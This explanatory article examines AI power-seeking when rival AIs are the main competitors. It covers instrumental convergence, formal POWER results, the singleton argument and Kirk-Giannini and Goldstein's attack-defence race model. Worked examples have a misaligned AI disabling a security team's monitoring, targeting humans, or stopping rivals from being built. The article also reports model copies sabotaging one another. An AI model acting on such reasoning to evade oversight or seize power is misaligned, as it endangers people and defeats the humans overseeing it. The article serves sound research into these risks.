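# Rival AI Systems as the Main Competitors in AI Power-Seeking

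## What does it mean to call other AIs the main competitors?

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the resources, access, influence, or continued operation that help one achieve one's goals. Several companies build advanced AI at the same time, and each runs many copies of its systems and keeps releasing new versions, so an AI that sought power would find other AIs in its way as well as people. Researchers who worry about power-seeking have often described a contest between one powerful AI and humanity, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) already noted that such systems would compete with each other as well as with humans. Calling other AIs the *main* competitors is a stronger claim. Whether it is true, and whether it would be good news for people, depends on what "main competitor" means.

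### Why an AI might seek power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some subgoals help with most final goals, which are the things an agent wants for their own sake. Getting money is an everyday example, since it would help both someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to endow a hospital. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its standard wording in 2012. He wrote that certain things raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists the usual candidates, including staying in operation, protecting one's goals from alteration, and acquiring resources and information, and observes that most of these are forms of power or ways of getting it.

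Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's wording combines the claim that something would be useful to an agent with the claim that the agent will pursue it. For example, Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many AIs would seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish this.

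Tarsney is more sympathetic. He finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but he also shows that we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its final goals. He argues that the idea predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Rivals affect whether an AI meets this condition, because its chance of near-absolute power depends largely on whether anyone of comparable strength is there to oppose it.

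Carlsmith restricts his argument about power-seeking to AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to work out what gaining power over people would achieve. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but models only the game, so it lacks the third property.

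A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. Some authors apply the word to goals and others to behaviour. Carlsmith, for instance, applies it only to unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives, which excludes an accident caused by a broken sensor. Misalignment also comes in degrees. Thorstad imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned by the usual definitions but gives little cause for concern.

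### Where rivals come from

A rival AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the AI under discussion. "Rival" describes a relation between two AIs, whereas "misaligned" describes an AI's relation to people, so a rival may be aligned or misaligned. A well-behaved AI that guards a company's network is a rival to a misaligned one trying to break out of it. Two well-behaved AIs can also be rivals, for example when each faithfully serves a different firm and both firms want the same contract. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) makes the general point that aligning AIs with different actors does not prevent conflict when the actors' interests diverge.

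The most familiar rival is another developer's system, with its own hardware and staff. How much of an obstacle it presents depends partly on lag time, which is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. A rival two weeks behind poses quite a different problem from one two years behind. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make lag time one of the central quantities in their models in a draft paper on how many extremely capable AIs to expect.

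A rival may also be a copy of the same system with different instructions. Developers can duplicate software cheaply, and as Hammond and colleagues observe, they can spread the cost of training one system over millions of running instances. In one experiment, the AI company Anthropic told three instances of the same model to move the same piece of software into a new programming language, but named a different language to each. None of the three knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that instances of every model tested soon took the others' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. The experiment shows that conflicting instructions are enough to set copies against each other, but not that the copies wanted power for any larger purpose.

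The third kind of rival is the successor version. A developer might find that an AI has learned the wrong goal and train a corrected replacement. Tarsney explains why an agent with a fixed goal would, by default, resist having that goal changed. If a machine whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible were changed to make as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips. Replacement by a system with other goals threatens the old goal in much the same way. A successor is also hard to oppose because it usually has the developer's support and may take over the computers the older version ran on.

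A competitor may also be a system that nobody has built yet. It may turn out stronger than any system now running, but it cannot yet defend itself, make threats or bargain. An AI that wanted to prevent it would have to act on what already exists, such as the laboratory, the supply of computer chips, the officials who give permission, or the researchers. A conflict between AIs can therefore turn into a conflict with people, even if the AI has no other reason to harm them.

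### One power or several

In a unipolar outcome, a single agent holds the power that shapes the future, and in a multipolar outcome, several agents hold it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply these terms to superintelligences, AIs that greatly exceed human ability in virtually every field, and they allow that several such agents may cooperate as well as fight. The number of powerful agents does not by itself determine how people fare. Carlsmith compares the human position to that of chimpanzees today, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution rules it.

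The related term "singleton" comes from Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). It means a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and control the main features of its domain. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligent computer, but also a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. He thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

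A singleton also does not have to be a single mind. Bostrom suggests that one could form if a moral code spread until every important agent followed it and helped to enforce it. By that standard, a thousand AIs with different goals would make up one singleton if they were bound by an effective common code. The number of AIs is therefore a poor guide to the number of separate powers, and an alliance of AIs that began as a multipolar arrangement could become nearly unipolar.

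A technological lead is one way to establish a singleton. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up. He later called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, and *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his 2014 definition: "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". The 2023 paper then adopts a more specific test, which requires the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. This test is hard to meet because even a far weaker rival could deny the leader the advantage by keeping one move that the leader cannot counter, such as a hidden copy of itself or a credible way of destroying what both sides want.

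The advantage is a lead, and its holder might or might not go on to establish the order called a singleton.

### Three meanings of "main competitor"

Someone who says that an AI's main competitors are other AIs may have any of three things in mind:

- **The main threat** is the party most able to block the AI's goals.
- **The richest holder** is the party with the resources that would help the AI most, such as computing power, money or access to important systems.
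- **The first target** is the party it pays the AI to act against first.

A hypothetical example shows how these can differ. System A is a misaligned AI working inside a company, and it aims to stay in operation and widen its reach. System B, at another company, is nearly as capable and has opposing goals. A estimates a 30 per cent chance that B will wreck its plans, and a 10 per cent chance that its own company's small security team will catch it and shut it down. A third company owns large data centres that would be useful to A, and pays no attention to either system.

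B is the main threat, and the data-centre company is the richest holder. But B has strong defences, so an attack on it would succeed only one time in five and, in expectation, reduce the danger from B by 6 percentage points (a fifth of 30). Disabling the security team's monitoring software would succeed nine times in ten and reduce the danger from the team by 9 points (nine-tenths of 10). If A can make only one move now, and both moves take about the same resources, A does better to act against the security team first, even though B is three times as dangerous.

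The answer depends on the numbers. If an attack on B succeeded four times in ten, it would remove 12 points, and B would become the first target as well as the main threat. One party could even fill all three roles, such as a rival AI with weak defences and the world's largest stock of chips. But the example shows that even if AIs would fear each other most, it doesn't follow that they would attack each other first or leave people alone.

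Even that last step fails when the target really is another AI, because people can still be seriously harmed as bystanders or pawns. A bystander is someone harmed by a contest without being its target, such as a patient in a hospital that loses power when A attacks the electricity supply to B's computers. A pawn is someone one side uses to win, such as an employee whom A bribes to plant a fault in B's software. Neither is a competitor in any of the three senses.

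### Four positions

The simplest view is that AIs with conflicting goals would mostly fight each other. Each AI's most capable opponents would be other AIs, so those would be its main threat and its first targets. People would matter mainly as bystanders or pawns.

A second view accepts that other AIs are the main threat to a power-seeking AI but expects it to attack humans, because humans can build rivals. Tarsney mentions a broader form of this worry, that a superintelligent AI's best route to power might include wiping out or enslaving humans so that they could not threaten its power later. Humans could threaten it by building another AI, for example. An AI that reasoned this way might attack people even if it did not see them as much of a danger in themselves.

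Others expect AIs to ally against humans. Some people have proposed playing misaligned AIs off against each other. They reason that AIs whose goals differ from ours probably have goals that differ from each other's too, and so could be given reasons to betray one another. The online essay *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that they would ally instead (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's). Such an alliance would be a form of collusion, meaning cooperation between AIs against the interests of the people they work for or deal with. Its members would face a commitment problem if they all stood to gain from a deal but couldn't trust each other to keep it, for instance once humans no longer posed a common threat.

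The remaining position is that the lasting presence of several AIs would keep any one of them from dominating. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) describes the situation this requires, in which the AIs have different goals, each holds only part of the world's power, and none can destroy or control the others. The paper assumes that this situation would be stable for a significant time, but not forever. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that multipolar outcomes would be safer for humanity than unipolar ones, but warn that persistent conflict between the AIs could cause human casualties. On this view, other AIs remain the main threat to any AI that seeks power, and the strength of that threat is supposed to keep a first strike from being worthwhile.

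## When does gaining power mean taking it from others, and from whom first?

Each of these positions assumes that an AI gains power at someone else's expense, but people often gain power without taking it from anyone. Someone who learns to read a map, for example, can reach more places without limiting where others can go. Researchers have tried to define power precisely enough to prove when agents would seek it, but most of their proofs concern one agent acting alone, and the results about several agents rest on stronger assumptions.

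### One agent and its options

The best-known measure comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. Its actions set the chances of where it goes next, and a reward function, which stands in for its goal, gives each state a score. To measure how much power a state confers, they imagine many possible reward functions and ask how well a perfect decision-maker starting from that state could do on each. They write the result in capitals, to distinguish it from the everyday word:

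POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards when its goal is R. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front converts the total to roughly a reward per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit for an agent that looks far ahead.

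Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets an average reward of 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a POWER of 2/3, and one that can settle in the best of three has a POWER of 3/4. More options mean more POWER, though each extra option adds less than the one before.

Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They measure "most" by shuffling a reward function's scores among the states. Suppose an agent cares only about the long run and can end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown. If the three states have different scores, shutdown gets the top score in a third of the possible shufflings, and in the rest the agent does better by staying on. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. A dead player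 stays on one "game over" screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other situations, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's normal scoring.

None of this involves a second agent with its own goals. Even the ghosts in Pac-Man are part of the environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which look far ahead would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower others. An agent can keep its options open just by staying switched on, which takes nothing from anyone unless someone wants to switch it off.

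### When one position is more powerful than another

Tarsney defines power by what an agent can bring about. The agent faces a tree of choices and chance events, and each plan it could follow produces a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities over the final outcomes. A position gives the agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney then asks what a "random agent" would choose. This agent maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and its goals are drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and excludes only complete indifference.

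If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it, though the extra lotteries may be of no use to the agent. The agent will choose the larger position with probability 1 only if it extends the agent's range in every direction, as more money or computing power might. The agent would then even run some risk to reach it. Tarsney also compares positions that offer different outcomes, by relabelling the outcomes to see whether one range would fit inside the other. These results are weaker, but under his stricter version a random agent still leans towards the larger range.

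These comparisons can't settle every choice when an agent's goals are unknown. Tarsney's proof works for any set of three or more outcomes. With four, an agent in one position can veto any one outcome, which leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. An agent in another position can boost any one outcome to a chance of 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the veto, since the boost would leave a 1/6 chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the rest prefers the boost, which gives that outcome a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. For an AI with a rival, destroying the rival is a little like the veto, and seizing a data centre is a little like the boost. We can't tell which gives the AI more power until we know what it wants.

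An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so it would be at least as well placed as in any other position, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney contrasts this with a complex multipolar world like today's, where seeking power usually carries great risks and closes off some good options, such as a quiet private life. Rivals could therefore weaken the incentive to seek power, at least until only one serious rival is left.

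Tarsney's definition doesn't require power to be a fixed quantity that agents must divide. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them proposed, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. He thinks power must become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, since one can get its way only if the others can't stop it. But he offers this as a plausible idea without working it out formally, and his theorems don't show that a power-seeking agent will try to disempower anyone.

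### Adding other players

In 2021 Stavrianos began to fill this gap in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised. Each player in the game has a goal that the others may not know, and a strategy that determines how it will act for each goal it might have. A player's POWER is the highest reward it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, if everyone else kept to their current strategies.

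Stavrianos's main result is that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total. It equals the total only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. This follows because a player's POWER can't be less than the reward it expects, since it could always keep its current strategy, and the players' expected rewards add up to the fixed total. Any POWER above the total therefore comes from mistakes that some player could correct.

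For example, suppose Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins a prize worth 1 if their choices match, and Ben wins it if they differ. If both always choose heads, Ann wins every time, so her POWER is 1. But Ben could win every time by switching to tails, so his POWER is also 1, and the sum is 2. If both choose at random with equal chances, neither can expect more than 1/2 by changing strategy, so each has POWER 1/2 and the sum falls to 1.

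As Stavrianos wrote in the discussion below the post, playing better has no effect on your own POWER but reduces your opponents'. An AI that fixes its own security holes takes power from any rival that could have used them, even if it never touches the rival's computers. Power becomes scarcer as the players become more competent, and once they all play as well as they can, one player's POWER can rise only if another's falls.

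A commenter, adamShimi, objected that this is pretty obvious, since better play by one side in such a game leaves less for the other. Turner replied that he had at first expected the players' POWER always to add up to the fixed total, and was surprised to be wrong. The more serious limitation is the assumption that the game is constant-sum. Two AIs with different goals could both lose from a war that wrecked the data centres they wanted, or both gain from a trade. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, has only a partial result for games in which everyone gets the same reward. It leaves the general link between conflicting goals and scarce power as a hypothesis.

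Edouard Harris studied cases between shared and conflicting goals by simulating two agents on a three-by-three grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. Each agent's goal assigned a random score to each of the 81 combinations of squares the two could occupy. The human agent first learned to pursue its goal while the AI moved at random. Harris then froze the human's behaviour and let the AI learn the best response to it, assuming that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people do. Harris repeated this for many pairs of goals and calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of squares.

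When the two agents always had the same goal, their POWER was identical whatever their positions. The human had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI was in the central square than when they were reversed, because the AI could make better use of the freedom to move. When the agents' goals were unrelated, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. The correlation between their POWER was about −0.5, where −1 would mean perfect opposition. The correlation between their goals had to reach about 0.2 before this conflict disappeared on average, although that figure depends on how Harris mixed shared and unrelated goals.

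The agents in this experiment couldn't block each other or take anything from each other, and they could even stand in the same square. They came into conflict only because each one's score depended on where both stood, so as the AI pursued its own goal, it kept changing something the human cared about. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) went on to study a larger grid and agents that interact physically.

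So two agents may compete without having opposed goals, provided that each cares about things the other changes. But Harris's set-up is more like a contest between a fast AI and slow humans than one between two AIs of similar speed, where both would adapt to each other. The goals in his set-up were also random scores for every detail of a tiny world, and developers don't choose goals that way. They might even try to make an AI's success depend on other people's power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure of human power for AI systems to increase, and suggests that this might be safer than giving them goals directly.

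### From useful to pursued

An AI might have a use for a rival's computers and still leave them alone, just as Thorstad would leave the bank alone. He makes this point against Turner and colleagues in particular. Their theorem counts how many shufflings of an agent's goal favour staying on, but an agent acts on the goal it actually has. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most shufflings of his values would have him commit a crime instead. But his good behaviour isn't luck, because he could not easily have ended up with those other values. He argues that the same may be true of an intelligent AI with reasonable training.

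He also argues that counting options can lead to implausible predictions. In his example, the single shutdown state is replaced with a huge network of states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland can offer more options than the rest of the agent's world, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going in. If that were a good prediction, we could make dangerous AIs harmless by telling them about Dreamland. A sensible agent would more likely notice that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and treat Dreamland like shutdown. In that case, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states.

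Even an agent that wants to keep its options open might have reason not to disempower others. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans could close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The point also applies to rival AIs, since an agent that eliminates a rival can no longer trade with it.

Tarsney partly answers the objection. He accepts that an AI might dislike seeking power in itself, so we couldn't be certain it would choose power in any given case. But if we knew nothing about its goals, a built-in dislike of power would seem no more likely than a built-in taste for it, so the usefulness of power might still make the AI more likely to seek it than not. He adds that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*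 (Turner, 2022) addresses a different objection, that real AIs are not perfect decision-makers, by extending the theorems to a wide range of imperfect decision procedures that designers could direct at many different goals.

Both answers depend on our not knowing which goals an AI will have, but developers do know something about this because they choose the training data and test the results. Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't predict what a trained system will do. Turner has since come closer to this view. On his own website, he has added a warning to Stavrianos's post, saying that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals. He thinks rewards shape the system during training but need not be what it ends up trying to get.

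Thorstad's evidence that training will produce good values is thin, however. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused. A refusal in conversation doesn't show how a system would behave halfway through a long task with real tools.

His objection is also weaker when applied to conflict between AIs than to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. AIs can come into conflict over much smaller stakes, as Anthropic's three instances did over a programming language. And an AI that learned to care about people's welfare might not care about another AI's.

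### Choosing whom to act against first

Suppose an AI decides to take power from someone and must choose whom to target first. The example of systems A and B included only how much danger each move would remove. A fuller calculation multiplies the chance of success by what success would be worth, then subtracts what the AI would lose by trying. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and the units could be any resource the AI wants.

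| | Rival AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Units held | 40 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cost of trying | 15 | 3 |
| Net gain | 5 | 15 |
| Net gain if beating the rival also averts a later loss of 30 | 20 | 15 |

The rival holds 40 units of resources and the humans hold 20. The AI has a 50% chance of taking the rival's resources and would use 15 units in the attempt, so its expected net gain is 5. It has a 90% chance of taking the humans' resources and would use 3 units, so its expected net gain is 15. The AI would therefore target the humans first, even though the rival holds more.

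The rival might also do damage later if the AI leaves it alone. If that damage is 30 units, beating the rival is worth 70 units instead of 40. Half of 70, minus 15, is 20, so the rival becomes the first target. This happens whenever the later damage exceeds 20 units.

The rival's growth rate affects almost every figure in its column. A rival that keeps adding computing power will have more to take, but it will also be harder to beat and able to do more damage. Rapid growth therefore mostly gives the AI a reason to act early, if it can act at all.

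A target's defences determine the AI's chance of success and how much it loses in the attempt. With the same losses in the attempt and none later, the AI would need a 75 per cent chance of success against the rival to find it as attractive a target as the humans. Alternatively, better human defences could cut the AI's chance against people from 90 to 40 per cent, making them no more attractive a target than the rival.

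How much the two AIs' goals conflict mainly affects the later loss. If the rival wanted nearly the same things, it would use its power in ways the AI mostly liked, so the AI might lose very little by leaving it alone. If their goals were directly opposed, anything the rival gained later would be a loss for the AI. The AI's own goal matters too. An AI that mainly wants to avoid one outcome, like the agent that preferred the veto, may care more about the later loss than about the 40 units, while an AI whose goal needs enormous resources may care more about the units.

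An AI's scruples about harming people would count against targeting humans. If they outweighed 10 units of gain, the rival would be the first target even without a later loss. A firm rule against harming people would rule out targeting them whatever the other numbers were.

The table leaves out what happens when an attack fails. If a surviving rival struck back and did 10 units of damage, attacking it would be worth 15 instead of 20, no more than attacking humans.

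The calculation changes again if the AI can make two moves. This example keeps the later loss of 30, ignores retaliation, and assumes that the AI's prospects against humans stay the same throughout. Attacking the rival and then the humans is worth 20 plus 15, or 35. If the AI instead attacks the humans first and uses what it takes from them to raise its chance against the rival to 60 per cent, the second attack is worth 27, for a total of 42. The AI would then do better to attack the humans first, although a single attack on the rival would be worth more than a single attack on them. But if the rival used the delay to strengthen its defences, and the AI's chance fell to 40 per cent, the total would be only 28, and the AI would do better to attack the rival first.

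Stopping a rival from being built could be an AI's best move, even though an unbuilt rival has nothing to take. Suppose the rival would eventually cause the same loss of 30, and that the AI would lose 3 by trying to prevent this and have a 90 per cent chance of success. The attempt would be worth 24 (0.9 × 30 − 3), more than either attack in the table.

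## Why would a leading AI try to stop rivals from emerging?

Some writers expect the first very capable AI to try to stop any other AI from reaching its level. This is the singleton argument, and it has four premises:

1. The leading AI has goals that it could pursue further if nobody were able to stop it.
2. An AI that comes later could grow strong enough to stop it.
3. Stopping a rival costs less while it is weak, or before anyone has built it, than after it has grown.
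4. The leading AI has the means to stop its rivals, and it would gain enough to justify the risk.

If all four are true, the leading AI will act early against anything that could become a rival.

Most of the dispute is about whether a leading AI would have the means to stop rivals, and whether the risk would be worth taking. The argument also covers quieter methods than open war. Bostrom notes that people might hardly notice a singleton run by a superintelligent machine, because it could confine itself to enforcing a few background conditions. One such condition could be a limit on how powerful any other AI may become, as Sebastian Hagen suggests in the discussion below Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The leader could then leave weaker AIs running and interfere only with those that were getting too strong,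 for instance by corrupting a training run or buying up the chips it needed.

### Why an AI might use a lead that a state did not

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the choice as striking at once and winning, or giving up the advantage and going through the whole Cold War, and says the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike in 1947. The essay argues that superintelligence would be a similarly decisive advantage, but that its owner might be able to use it without bloodshed, perhaps to replace a hostile government. That would remove one of the main reasons for restraint.

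In 2014, Bostrom considered what might keep someone with such a lead from setting up a singleton. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a summary of his book, lists his reasons: goals that extra resources serve only up to a point, decision rules that don't aim for the best possible result, confusion and uncertainty, coordination problems, and the drawbacks of a takeover. According to Grace, he thought a superintelligence with a decisive lead would be more likely than a human group to use it.

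Some of these restraints might be weaker in an AI. Most governments already have much of what they want, so they would not risk it all on even odds. Larks, a commenter on Grace's post, makes this point about the nuclear case. The United States would probably have declined a 50 per cent chance of ruling the world if the other 50 per cent meant its own destruction. An AI that valued every extra galaxy as much as the last might accept that gamble.

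Coordination is also harder for people. Bostrom, quoted by Productivity Readers, says that conspirators about to seize power have to worry both that outsiders will infiltrate them and that a smaller group of insiders will overthrow them afterwards. An AI acting alone has no fellow conspirators, and one made up of many copies might be able to rely on all of them. But Anthropic's experiment showed that copies don't automatically act as one.

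The nuclear comparison is also open to question. Another commenter, Lumifer, doubts that the United States could have won so easily, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and might not have been crippled by losing a few cities. If Lumifer is right, the case is weaker evidence of how a state behaves when it has a decisive lead.

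An AI could also have every restraint on Bostrom's list. For example, a system trained to follow firm rules already has a decision rule that doesn't aim for the best possible result, and Thorstad would say we have no reason to assume that training will fail to produce such a rule. Bostrom's comparison shows that we can't count on an AI to hold back for the reasons states do, but it leaves open whether an AI would have reasons of its own.

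### A race between attack and defence

An AI that wanted to use its lead would still have to act before its rival could protect itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race in their draft. They consider two AIs that plan strategically and seek power, so they take the first premise of the singleton argument for granted. Both AIs start preparing as soon as they can, the first to attack and the second to defend itself, and the first knows that it is first. An attack permanently disempowers a target that has no defence, and always fails against one that has finished its defence.

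The model uses four lengths of time:

- **Takeoff time** runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals on its own and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- **Lag time** is the delay between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- **Attack time** is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time** is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

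The first AI can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The second AI is safe once the lag time, its own takeoff time and its defence time have passed. The first AI therefore wins if

takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels out:

attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 10 days to prepare and a defence takes 7. If the second AI lags by 2 days, it finishes its defence 9 days after the end of the first AI's takeoff and survives. If it lags by 4 days, it would finish on day 11, one day after the attack. The second AI can therefore lose even if it prepares its defence faster than the first AI prepares its attack.

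The speed of takeoff, which people who write about AI risk argue about a great deal, doesn't matter in this model because both AIs have the same takeoff time and only timing decides whether an attack works. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein contrast this with an example of Bostrom's, in which a project has a six-month lead and takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. Progress is slow for nine months, until the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and the last stretch takes only three months. When the leader becomes a strong superintelligence, its follower is still six months behind and three months away from the point where progress speeds up, so the gap in ability has become enormous.

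Bostrom's version is more realistic if a stronger AI can break through defences that would stop a weaker one, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff would matter again in a model that allowed for this. Takeoff time also matters if the two AIs differ. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that building an aligned system might take extra time or resources. If the second developer spent 30 more days on takeoff to make its system safe, the effect would be the same as adding 30 days to its lag.

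### What the model predicts

Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack and the defence would really take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn guesses about them into a probability that the first AI wins. Their first method needs only a guess about which of the three is longest. If either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, the first AI is bound to win. If the attack takes longest, the first AI wins only if the lag and the defence together take longer than the attack.

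In their example, someone expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, with a defence taking about half as long as an attack. This person might give the six possible orders these probabilities:

| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the first AI win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
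| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Possibly |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Possibly |

The four certain wins add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the first AI might also win in some of the remaining cases.

The second method gives each length of time a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, with an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far the true value is likely to be from the average. The first AI wins if its margin, which is lag plus defence minus attack, is above zero. In one case, the lag averages 60, the attack 6 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. The margin averages 57, with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the first AI is practically certain to win. In the other case, the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The margin averages −12, with a standard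 deviation of about 4.4, so the first AI's chance of winning is only about 0.003.

These results look more precise than our knowledge justifies. If the standard deviation of the lag in the second case were 15 instead of 3, and nothing else changed, the first AI's chance of winning would be about 0.22. Someone who is unsure how far apart the leading systems will be should rarely get a probability near 0 or 1.

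Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the first AI's chances are good, citing cybersecurity research that suggests attackers have the advantage when both sides spend little. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one at random. The attack fails only if they find the same flaw, which happens one time in a hundred. But if the defender has time to fix 99 of the flaws, one that the attacker finds at random will usually have been fixed already. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that heavy spending can therefore favour the defender. This weakens their case, because two very capable AIs fighting for survival would presumably both spend heavily.

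The lag is just as hard to estimate. Grace reports Bostrom's finding that leading projects in some past technological races were a few months to a few years ahead. That lead would be more than enough if an attack took days. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that gaps tend to shrink as more developers join, unless progress comes in unpredictable jumps. An attack might also take much longer than days if the AI had to defeat a company with backups, a security team and government support.

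### When an attack is worth the risk

An AI with a good chance of winning might still have more to lose than to gain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore extend their model to AIs that maximise expected utility. Write *p* for the leader's estimate of its chance of success, and u for how much it values each outcome. Attacking is better than leaving the rival alone if

*p* × u(victory) + (1 − *p*) × u(failure) > u(no attack)

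Solving this for *p* gives the chance of success above which an attack pays:

*p* > (u(no attack) − u(failure)) / (u(victory) − u(failure))

The top of the fraction is what the leader would lose by attacking and failing instead of staying at peace. The bottom is the whole difference between winning and failing. This table uses made-up values to show how much the threshold can vary:

| Situation | u(victory) | u(no attack) | u(failure) | An attack pays above |
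|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| Failing is no worse than not attacking | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Failing brings devastating retaliation | 100 | 60 | −500 | 93% |
| Sharing power is almost as good as winning | 100 | 95 | 20 | 94% |
| A rival would leave the AI almost nothing | 100 | 25 | 20 | 6% |

A leader with a 92 per cent chance of success would attack in the starting case, but not if it expected devastating retaliation or was nearly satisfied with its share. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than not attacking, even a tiny chance of success is enough reason to attack.

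The value of not attacking already includes the danger from the rival. Suppose peace would be worth 80 to the leader if it lasted, but the leader thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the rival will later overtake and destroy it, leaving it with 0. Not attacking is then worth 60, as in the starting case. The more likely the leader thinks this outcome is, the less not attacking is worth and the lower the threshold falls.

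Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that the leader would usually value victory far more than peace, and peace somewhat more than failure. Even a small chance of victory would then make an attack worthwhile, so they expect the leader to attack almost always unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as losing trade with the other AI or suffering its retaliation. But the model takes the value of each outcome as an input, so it can't be used to work out whether these penalties would be large. Someone who expects AIs to gain a lot from trade, or to be capable of severe retaliation, can use the same model to predict peace.

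The leader could defend itself instead of attacking. A laggard's attack succeeds only if the lag plus the time the attack takes is less than the time the leader needs to finish its defence, so a leader with a long head start could usually finish first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still expect the leader to attack, because they rate a failed attack about as highly as a successful defence, which would also leave two hostile AIs facing each other.

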